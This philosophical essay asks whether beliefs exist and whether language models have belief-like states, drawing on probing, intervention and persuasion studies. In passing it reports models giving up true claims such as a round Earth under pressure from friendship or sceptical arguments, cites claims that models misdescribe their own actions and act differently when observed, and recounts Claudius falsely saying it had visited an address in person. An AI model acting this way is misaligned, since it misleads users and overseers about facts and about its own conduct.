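These philosophers all make claims about what people mean by "belief", which psychologists can test by asking them. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had people rate how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People found it natural to say that the company believed its profits would soon rise, but odd to say that it was feeling great joy. A company has no brain, so its belief can't be a brain state. But people may have taken the sentence about belief figuratively, as they would "the stock market is nervous".

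Bryce Huebner avoided this problem in 2010 by asking about individuals, some with a human brain and some with a computer in its place. People ascribed beliefs to those with computers about as readily as to those with brains, but were less ready to ascribe feelings to those with computers. This suggests that people don't think belief requires neurons. Fodor can accept this, because a computer could also have inner states with content.

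Another set of studies counts against Stich's requirement. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri (2014) gave participants descriptions of people with delusions, such as a man who insists that an impostor has replaced his wife but does little about it. The participants judged that he believes what he says, though some philosophers deny this because it doesn't guide his actions as a belief should. If ordinary people ascribe belief even when speech and action don't match, evidence of such mismatches won't show that there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

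On the whole, these results favour the lighter views. But none of these experiments tested what people would say if neuroscientists found nothing like beliefs in anyone's brain, and people may have no settled answer.

### Are the causes of action finer than any belief?

Bermúdez (2012), in *Arguing For Eliminativism*, writes that the more he learns about experimental psychology and neuroscience, the less value he sees in talk of beliefs and desires. He is dissatisfied with Churchland's best-known arguments and develops others from Churchland's work. He accepts that the brain represents things, but he thinks eliminativists should argue that the representations that produce action represent features too fine for the words people use to report beliefs. As Conscious Entities' *Eliminating common sense* (2015) explains, he avoids Boghossian's objection that eliminativists deprive their own sentences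 of meaning, because he is not attacking content in general.

Part of his case, like the pluralists', is that people need to think about beliefs less often than philosophers suppose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so neither has to work out what the other believes. Conscious Entities replies that people often need to consider what a speaker has in mind, for example when a guest hints that it is getting late. The dilemma is also a poor example for an eliminativist, because a suspect who reasons this way relies on his own beliefs about the sentences.

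The more important part concerns what produces action. Bermúdez appeals to the hypothesis that one visual system recognises things and another guides movement. Its best-known evidence comes from a woman, D.F., whose brain damage left her unable to say how a slot was tilted. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues reported that she could still turn a card to the correct angle as she posted it through the slot. Whatever registered the angle in her brain doesn't seem to have been a belief.

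The evidence from healthy people is less clear. A 1995 study found that an illusion which made a disc look bigger had little effect on how wide people opened their fingers to pick it up. But when Karl Kopiske and his colleagues tested 144 people in 2016, the illusion affected their grasp of the disc about as much as their judgement of its size.

Even in D.F.'s case, belief still explains part of what she did. She posted the card because she wanted to do what the experimenters asked and knew there was a slot in front of her. The finer representation explains the angle of her hand, but not why she posted the card at all.

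Bermúdez also draws on research about how situations affect behaviour. In a famous 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to give a talk, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered to help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. The students might well have denied that being late could matter so much. But the experimenters had put them in a hurry by telling them they were late, so the experiment changed the students' behaviour by changing their beliefs.

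Bermúdez would have a much stronger case if changing people's beliefs usually made no difference to their choices, but changing details they could not describe had a large effect. Beliefs might then be like the curses muttered by supposed witches, which were real but did not kill cows. Someone with a light-duty view could still ascribe beliefs, but Horgan and Woodward could not, because they think beliefs cause behaviour.

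### Total loss or revision?

Churchland describes a partial elimination of folk psychology that has already happened. People once believed literally that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. They gave this up but continued to attribute anger and jealousy to other people. Hutto and Myin would narrow folk psychology's range further by denying that infants and animals have beliefs.

Science might also divide belief into several categories. Ramsey argues in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that dividing a category is not eliminating it. He finds it ironic that people who object to putting unlike things under one label have done so with "eliminativism". Tümkaya replies in *Method Before Ontology* (2026) that such changes do count as eliminativism. He argues that the early eliminativists were mainly proposing a way to revise or retire psychological terms as science advances,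 and notes that the Churchlands prefer to call their view "revisionary materialism". Ramsey's usage is better for deciding whether Anna has beliefs, because the things in a category can still exist after science divides it. Jade, for example, still existed after a French chemist showed in 1863 that the name covered two different minerals.

Belief could turn out to be like jade. Stich describes an elderly woman, Mrs T, who was losing her memory. She could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was dead. It is hard to say whether she believed he had been assassinated, and a better psychology might describe her without using the word "belief". It might also distinguish what people sincerely say from what guides their habits. In cases like Anna's, the two would usually match, and it would still be true that she thought someone was knocking.

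Desire may already be dividing in this way. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine from parts of rats' brains and found that the rats would no longer seek food, even when starving. But when given sugar, the rats still licked their lips as normal rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded that wanting something and liking it depend on different processes, which may explain why some addicts crave drugs they no longer enjoy. The everyday idea of desire combines wanting and liking, but nobody concludes that these addicts don't want the drugs.

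## What would show that a trained network lacks belief-like states, and what has been found?

Berridge and Robinson studied desire by removing dopamine from rats' brains. Researchers can't do that to Anna, and scans of human brains show little detail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers can read and change every number inside a trained network, so belief-like states should be easier to look for there than in a brain.

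The claim that a network lacks belief-like states might mean that nothing inside it keeps track of what is true, that something does but the network doesn't use it to produce its answers, or that the network's behaviour is too unstable to fit any ascription of beliefs. As of October 2026, nobody has established any of these for language models in general, though there is some evidence for each in particular cases.

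### Four conditions

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of calculation update these lists, and the model uses the last one to give every possible next token a probability. Researchers call the numbers calculated along the way activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest that if a model has beliefs, its activations should mark some claims as true and others as false. They propose that these marks count as belief-like to the extent that they meet four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

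Researchers usually look for signs of belief-like states with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, for example to tell whether the sentence the network is processing is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it to produce its answers.

Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right about things the network should know, such as the capital of France. Otherwise they could not help explain why it answers so many questions correctly. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports a near failure. When researchers applied probes to single tokens in models' step-by-step reasoning, the probes distinguished true from false only about 55% of the time. The figure rose above 69% when they probed whole sentences instead, so the first result was partly due to where they had looked.

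Coherence requires a network's marks to fit together, so if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs quite well, but their test sentences contained no negations. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on the model LLaMA-30b. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not".

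Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found that a network's activations for a simple sentence are roughly

a = m + τg + τph

where m depends on the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The directions g and h are lists of numbers, like the activations themselves. Among affirmative sentences, true and false ones differ along both g and h, so a probe trained only on these may rely mainly on h. Among negated sentences the difference along h is reversed, and the probe gives wrong answers. A classifier that allowed for this was right about 94% of the sentences in one test, using the activations of a single layer of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. The earlier probes had failed, but the network did contain something that kept track of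 truth.

Uniformity requires the same kind of mark to work for cities, plants and numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, but they say they include the condition partly because it makes the marks useful to researchers. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, so failing this condition alone is a poor reason to say that it has none.

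A network uses these marks only if they affect what it does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter its activations to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the mark. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a similar intervention failed in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes could read information connected with the models' mistakes on medical questions, but adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations did not correct the mistakes. The models may not have been using the information, or the same adjustment may not suit every question.

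Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves to show that a network has belief-like states. A network might track what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check online, and on a test of settled facts this would look the same as tracking truth. A record of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would also be coherent.

### Evidence that networks represent things and use what they represent

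Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) begin their case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or describing the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. They could use probes on its activations to identify whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc, with an error rate of 1.7%.

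The probes might have computed the board position themselves from a record of the moves. To rule this out, Li and his colleagues changed the network's activations to represent a disc as having a different colour. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. This is strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board, although other researchers later suggested that it produces its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

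Similar experiments have worked on language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) cites a study in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento.

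Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust inner representations of the world. They argue that this holds on several theories of content, including those that appeal to natural selection, which can apply to networks because training also keeps whatever improves performance. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behavior in games suggests they may have such dispositions, though Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

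Goldstein and Levinstein also list results that count against representations. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and his colleagues found that GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent. A person who believes that Mary is Tom's mother will normally also believe that Tom is Mary's son. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but depend heavily on context. That is possible, but someone who explains every failure this way will never find evidence against representations.

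*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It used probes that look for a single direction in the activations, both in the main stream of information passing through the layers and in smaller components called attention heads. The larger models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that separated true from false consistently across topics.

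This is the most direct evidence so far that language models have belief-like states. Moderate coherence is only weak evidence against such states, since most of the students who read about Linda were incoherent too. The result on uniformity is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on many topics may find one mark that the network uses for all of them or combine several narrower marks.

### Do models stand by what they say?

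A model's answers might still be too unstable for anyone to say what it believes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims: that the Earth is round, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. The models at first defended these claims, often strongly. The researchers then appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised the way it argued, but offered no evidence against the claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about the truth.

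The researchers tested eight models in autumn 2025, and all of them gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough. For example, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat when a user asked it to trust the user's judgement over its own. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave way to sceptical arguments. The researchers argued that a model cannot check its reasoning without relying on that reasoning, so it has no grounds for rejecting any claim, even that 2 + 2 = 5.

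The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They also say both that they stopped as soon as a model gave way and that every conversation continued for 20 turns. These descriptions conflict, so it is hard to tell how often models recovered.

Sokol and colleagues expected anyone with core beliefs to keep them even when unable to answer an argument against them, but they did not test people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in a group misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. Nobody concluded that they had no beliefs about the lines. David Hume admitted that he could not answer his own sceptical arguments, but found that they seemed ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon. Similarly,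 the models' answers support a round Earth again at the start of each new conversation.

A belief that someone gives up under pressure was still a belief until then. The study is evidence that these five claims are not core beliefs for the models, which is all Sokol and colleagues conclude. They say explicitly that it doesn't show the models lack inner representations.

Models may be more consistent in other settings. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes, to test whether the choices were systematic or the models merely imitated the way people give reasons. They report that a statistical description of a model's choices could predict further choices well. This suggests that the model's behaviour is stable enough to interpret, at least for simple choices like these.

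### Should researchers start with behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that looking inside networks is the wrong place to start, because probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. A barrister may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and base her whole argument on it, without believing it. Both belief and acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with other states and cover many subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The barrister might still refuse to leave her client alone with her handbag, so we have to see what she does outside the courtroom to find out what she believes.

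Friedman and Duede add that what a probe finds depends on what researchers look for. Simple probes of the Othello network gave very different results when researchers looked for the discs of the player whose turn it was, rather than for black and white discs. They also give an example from biology. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and biologists first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. The biologists later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals, which led them to discover how the fish's brain filters such signals.

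Friedman and Duede use a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues as an example of what researchers can learn from behaviour alone. Models gave an opinion, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After reading about or debating the subject, the models often changed their stated opinions, and their choices changed accordingly. Friedman and Duede say that this is worth knowing whether or not models have beliefs. We would also expect roughly this behaviour from someone who has beliefs.

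The best reply starts from Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside models. We can learn what Anna believes from what she buys, avoids and bets on, but language models mostly produce text, and nobody can pay them to be honest. This point was stronger in 2024, before models commonly used other software to carry out long tasks. But Friedman and Duede themselves acknowledge that models' accounts of what they are doing are often misleading, and that models may behave differently when they detect an observer. Watching more behaviour will not always solve these problems.

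Friedman and Duede are right that a probe alone cannot show that a state is a belief. But the condition of use already connects a network's internal states with its behavior, and researchers could connect the two more closely. They could vary the stakes of a question and see whether the marks in the activations change along with the answer. If a model's answer changed but the mark did not, the mark would be more like a belief than like the barrister's acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone yet knows how to design suitable tests, but they do not show that such tests are impossible.

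Sokol and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which researchers would probe a model as it agrees that the Earth is flat. If its activations still represented the Earth as round, the model would probably be playing along with the user. If they now represented the Earth as flat, and the model went on to plan a voyage on that basis, it would be much harder to argue that it was only playing along.

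## Which accounts would survive if trained networks lacked belief-like states?

If researchers proved that a language model contains no belief-like states, Anna might still have them, just as a grandfather clock has cogwheels even though a digital watch has none. The proof might show that the network has no beliefs, but eliminativists claim that nobody has any. To support that claim with the proof, they need a reason to think that human brains work like the network in the relevant way.

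In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if certain networks are correct as psychological models of human memory, and not just as models of brain cells, then people have no beliefs. The main weakness of this argument is that they gave no evidence that human memory works like those networks, and studying a network alone could not provide any.

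They were open about defending only the conditional, and remarked that they "win by default" if its first part is false, because logicians count such a conditional as true. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can also accept the conditional and conclude that human memory works differently from the trained networks.

If someone tells Henry that his car keys are in the refrigerator, he can remember this at once, and he may later forget it without forgetting anything else. By contrast, researchers had to retrain a network of the kind Ramsey and colleagues described to teach it one more sentence, and the result differed from the old network in many places. Current language models can use a new fact as soon as it appears in a conversation, but they usually lose it when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

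A finding about networks could still bear indirectly on whether people have beliefs. Fodor argued that beliefs and desires must really exist because people predict one another so well by attributing them (Shevlin 2026, *Three frameworks for AI mentality*). People also predict language models fairly well by treating them as helpful assistants with beliefs and goals. If a model turned out to have no such states, the same kind of prediction would have succeeded without them, so successful predictions about people would be weaker evidence that people have them. People might still have beliefs of the kind Fodor describes.

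### A model that plans around Tuesday

Suppose a company trains a language model on years of its emails and has it manage Anna's diary. The staff meet every Tuesday at ten. The model never books anything else for Anna at that time, reminds her on Monday to read the minutes, and tells callers that she will be free by noon. It has no written note about the meeting to consult. Researchers work out how it does this and find thousands of narrow habits, such as a tendency to suggest Wednesday when a caller asks for a morning appointment early in the week. They conclude, correctly, that no state inside the model has the content that there is a meeting on Tuesday.

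Nobody has shown that any current language model lacks belief-like states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representations best explain some of what models do, but leaves open whether any of those representations are beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network a little like the imagined model, with only four units between its inputs and its output, and trained it to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. It then correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in its training. Because each connection helped to store many sentences, they thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular claim had affected an answer. But they accepted that the network as a whole stored the information, which the diary model does not do.

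### If belief is part of a theory

According to heavy-duty theory-theory, people use a theory in which beliefs are inner states that have content and cause behaviour. If that is what beliefs are, the diary model does not believe that there is a meeting on Tuesday, and Anna is wrong if she says it does. If nothing in the model had content, it would have no beliefs. But this would not show that Anna has no beliefs, or that people understand one another without a theory.

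The consequences for folk psychology would be far more serious if neuroscientists found that Anna's brain worked like the model. On the heavy-duty view, nobody would then have beliefs. Theory-theorists could still be right that people understand one another by using a theory, but that theory would be false.

A less drastic discovery about the brain might also threaten folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. They think folk psychology assumes that, if he concludes the butler is lying, he inferred this from one of these facts or both, and that there is usually a right answer about which. If his brain stored everything he knew together, with no separate state for each belief, there might be no answer,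 even if the store as a whole had content. Egan questions whether folk psychology requires such separate states, so this discovery would threaten only the versions of the theory that do require them.

On a light-duty version, believing that there is a meeting on Tuesday is roughly behaving, and being disposed to behave, as someone with that belief would. The diary model does this, so it has the belief. The researchers' finding therefore doesn't refute this version for either the model or people. Erratic behaviour would be a bigger problem for it. If the model kept Tuesday mornings free when callers wrote in English but filled them when callers wrote in French, it would be unclear what the model believed. If most people behaved like that most of the time, the light-duty theory would be false of people too.

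Lewis's definition falls between these versions, because it requires inner states that fill causal roles but doesn't require them to resemble sentences. Perhaps the thousands of habits together fill the role of the belief about Tuesday, since the old emails produced them and they keep the diary clear. But if the same habits also helped to fill the roles of many other beliefs, it would be hard to pick out a separate state for each belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Lewis's approach among others, and concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. Language agents are programs that use a language model to make and carry out plans, and many keep written notes, so it is easier to find something that fills each role in a language agent than in the diary model.

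### If people simulate or interpret

Simulation theory would survive the finding, because it is about how Anna predicts the model's behavior. She can imagine having a meeting on Tuesday morning, notice she would turn down a dentist's appointment at that time, and expect the model to do the same. On Goldman's version, she would then attribute a belief like her own to the model. Whether that attribution is true depends on what a belief is, which simulation theory doesn't settle.

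The finding would, however, count against the usual explanation of why simulation works, which is that the two minds are alike. Anna would be simulating something that might work quite differently from her. She would succeed because its training on human writing had made its behaviour like a person's.

Language models sometimes differ from people in ways that make simulation inaccurate. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trouble that models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". Someone who imagined doing the task herself would expect any good writer to manage it. But a model may receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Such failures show that simulation predicts some models poorly, but people may still use it to predict them. Simulation theory would face a more serious problem if, in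 the test that Stich and Nichols proposed, people with impaired decision-making could still predict others normally.

Interpretivists would say that the model believes there is a meeting if attributing that belief is the best way to make sense of what it does. A complete description of its habits would also predict its behaviour, but nobody could work through it in time to know whether the model would accept an appointment. On this view, the finding doesn't refute the claim that the model has beliefs, unless one agrees with Davidson that reasons must also be causes. Davidson would need some event in the model to count as its taking the meeting into account, and it isn't obvious that any of the narrow habits could provide one.

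If the model's behaviour made little sense as a whole, interpretivists would have to deny that it had beliefs, and they would have to say the same of any person whose behaviour made as little sense. Puppets that Martians control from a distance pose a different problem, because their behaviour would make perfect sense but they still wouldn't seem to have beliefs.

### If belief belongs to a practice

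Followers of Wittgenstein hold that people ascribe beliefs on the basis of what others say and do in certain circumstances, and the finding doesn't change this. They needn't agree that the model is a believer, though. Bennett and Hacker would say that it isn't the kind of thing that can meet the criteria, whatever is inside it, since it arranges Anna's week around the meeting but doesn't take part in meetings itself.

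Evidence about people who talk about beliefs could weaken this account more. Suppose most of Anna's colleagues say that the model knows about the Tuesday meeting, but take it back as soon as someone describes the thousands of habits. That would suggest that they had been making a claim about the model's inner workings, much as doctors who recognised polio by its symptoms were talking about whatever caused those symptoms. Psychologists could easily test whether people respond this way.

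Hutto and Myin would not be surprised that the model works without inner content, since they think people do much of what they do without it. They tie content to making claims in a shared language, so they would have to decide whether the model makes a claim when it tells a caller that Anna is busy. If it doesn't, then on their account the model has no beliefs, but adult speakers still do.

Hutto and Myin should worry more about experiments that find inner states which can be false. Millière and Buckner describe how such an experiment might work. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether its activations represented the subject as plural, and if so, change them to represent it as singular. If the model then writes the correct verb, a false representation probably caused its mistake. Hutto and Myin could reply that the activations merely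 vary with grammatical number, and Millière and Buckner agree that a theory of content has to explain what makes a state correct. But if such experiments kept succeeding in animals, or in networks trained on something other than language, their reply would become less convincing.

Language models pose a separate problem for the narrative part of Hutto's view, because he thinks the best way to learn someone's reasons is to ask. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. As Shevlin recounts, Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. People also invent explanations of what they do, but if their explanations were usually as unreliable as Claudius's claims, Hutto could no longer recommend asking them.

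Pluralists would point out that Anna can predict what the model will do without considering its beliefs. It runs her diary, and anything that does that job properly keeps people free for their meetings. Finding that the model lacks belief-like states would not affect such predictions. But Andrews counts beliefs among the causes of intentional behaviour, so she might have to say either that the model's planning was not intentional or that it had other causes.

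Mindshaping would also survive, and developers already do something similar to language models. After training a model on text, they have people rank its answers and train it further to produce more of the kind people prefer. If Westfall is right that people can become believers partly because others treat them as believers, developers may be able to turn models into believers too. That conclusion would be less plausible if such correction failed to make models' behaviour steadier. The models that stopped saying the Earth is round in Sokol and colleagues' conversations had already received a great deal of it.

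On none of these accounts does the finding by itself show that people have no beliefs.

| Account | What the finding would refute | What it would leave alone | What would do more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty theory-theory | That the model believes there is a meeting | People's beliefs; the claim that people use a theory | Human brains that work like the model |
| Light-duty theory-theory | Nothing | Beliefs in people and in the model | Behaviour that fits no stable pattern |
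| Simulation theory | That simulation works only between similar minds | The claim that people simulate; whether anyone has beliefs | Normal predictions from people whose own decision-making is impaired |
| Interpretivism | Nothing, unless reasons must be causes | Beliefs in anything whose behaviour makes sense | Behaviour that makes little sense, or puppets whose behaviour makes perfect sense |
| Wittgensteinian practice | Nothing | The everyday criteria for belief | Speakers who take back ascriptions when they learn how something works |
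| Narrative practice with radical enactivism | Nothing | The beliefs of adult speakers | Inner states that can be false in creatures without language |
| Pluralism with mindshaping | At most, that a belief caused the model's planning | Predictions from roles and norms | Correction that fails to make behaviour steadier |

### Is every fluent network a believer?

Anyone who says that inner workings don't matter must either accept every system that behaves well enough as a believer or explain what some of them lack. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a huge list. Hardly anyone would say that it believed anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from Block's machine because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But the diary model,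 with its thousands of habits, is closer to it. An interpretivist who rejects Block's machine because of how it works has admitted that inner workings matter, and must then explain why narrow habits are enough for belief when a list is not. Dennett could reply that no real machine could store such a list, so anything that talks well must have picked up real patterns. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether Block's machine would have beliefs.

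Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop an account of fluency without belief called bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him. Even a new sentence can get its meaning this way. A simple program that replaced one name with another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and grammar come from people. The diary model's messages about the Tuesday meeting could similarly get their meaning from the old emails.

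Lederman and Mahowald think that this explanation has difficulty with names that a model invents. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a set of Sorbonne Université course slides on their paper, gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical figure and describe him under a new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied the reference. It is easier to suppose that the model intended to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, for anyone who gives interpretivism some credence, this is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, though they do not claim it is proof. Someone who thinks that belief requires inner states with content can fairly answer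 that a convenient explanation may still be false.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder argument, which Millière and Buckner place near interpretivism. They say that models plainly answer questions, and that answering requires beliefs and intentions, so models have both. But a speaking clock tells callers the time, and nobody infers that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever can rightly reply that models do far more than a clock, but then their conclusion rests on the range of what models do, not on the everyday word "answer".

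The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks language models have beliefs but lack most of the desires they appear to have. According to the Sorbonne slides, he thinks we can predict ChatGPT's varied answers about Balzac's wedding only by supposing it believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine. But he thinks its one basic desire is to play a game of producing suitable replies, as a chess computer's is to play chess. On this view, the diary model might believe that there is a meeting on Tuesday without wanting Anna to get there. Murray Shanahan objects that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next in a sentence about the country south of Rwanda is different from knowing where Burundi is. He thinks believers must share a world with other speakers and be able to check what they say against it. His objection fits the Wittgensteinian account best, and it would apply to a model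 even if researchers found many representations inside it.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin divides views about language models into three frameworks. On one of these, the "mindless machines" framework, it is both false and inappropriate to ascribe mental states to the models. Its supporters often say that a model just predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one can describe the same system at several levels. For example, scientists can explain how people detect heat by describing what this ability is for, how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry those signals, and these explanations do not compete. Likewise, describing a model's calculations doesn't rule out that it also has beliefs.

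Shevlin still finds something useful in the "mindless machines" argument. About 4% of people report having little or no mental imagery, yet many of them can work out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin therefore calls the concept of mental imagery "deep", because it depends on how someone performs a task. He thinks belief is comparatively "shallow". This view supports light-duty accounts, but Fodor would reject it, and Shevlin admits that models would probably not count as having beliefs on some demanding accounts.

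On "mere roleplay" views, talk of a model's beliefs is useful but not literally true, like talk about a character in a play. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, defends a version of this, treating the personality that a model takes on in conversation as a fictional character that the model generates. This view is much more limited than fictionalism about everyone, because someone can accept it and still think that people really have beliefs. Shevlin objects that we can usually explain a character's behaviour by what an actor or author intends, and asks what would explain the character's behaviour here if the model has no intentions. He doubts that pointing to the millions of people whose writing trained the model explains how it pursues a goal while taking in new information.

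Shevlin thinks the most promising approach is to treat models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have beliefs and desires to some degree but perhaps little else. He would ask how far a state responds to evidence, combines with other states and carries emotion, rather than whether it is a belief. He can then rank people, language models and chess computers without drawing a sharp line. He also suggests that people and models might share some broader kind of state, just as vertebrates and insects both see although their eyes use different light-sensitive cells. It would count against this suggestion if the diary model had only narrow habits where Anna had a belief, because the two might then share nothing except behaviour. Shevlin concedes that the search for a common kind could end that way.

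One can also keep the heavy-duty standard and deny that anyone has yet shown that a leading language model meets it. On this view, researchers have not found inner states with the right content through either probes or interventions, though they may later. Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments make this view harder to maintain but do not refute it. A model might mark the sentence "There is a meeting on Tuesday" as true whenever it reads it and still have no state with that content when planning Anna's week.

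### How steady must a believer be?

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models. One explains a model's behaviour by its history, for example that it talks about its feelings because it learned from people who do. The other, which they call the robustness strategy, is based on unstable performance. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor may suspect that she memorised the answers. Critics similarly conclude that a model lacks an ability when small changes to a task make it fail.

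Grzankowski and colleagues think that neither argument settles the matter. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Smaller and earlier models often made the same mistake. Nobody concludes from this mistake that people know nothing about the Bible, so one failure should not count for much against a model either. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs to models unless there is a good reason not to, but should be more careful about ascribing consciousness.

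This is reasonable, but someone who thinks only behaviour matters can't use all of their defence. To excuse a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they appeal to how it receives the word, which is a fact about its inner workings. Similarly, if the diary model sometimes booked appointments on Tuesday mornings, a heavy-duty theorist could look for a lasting state that it had failed to use. A light-duty theorist has only the pattern of bookings, and each wrong one makes it less clear that the model has the belief. She can tolerate some mistakes, since people also miss meetings they know about. But she needs a standard that most people would meet and an erratic enough model would fail.
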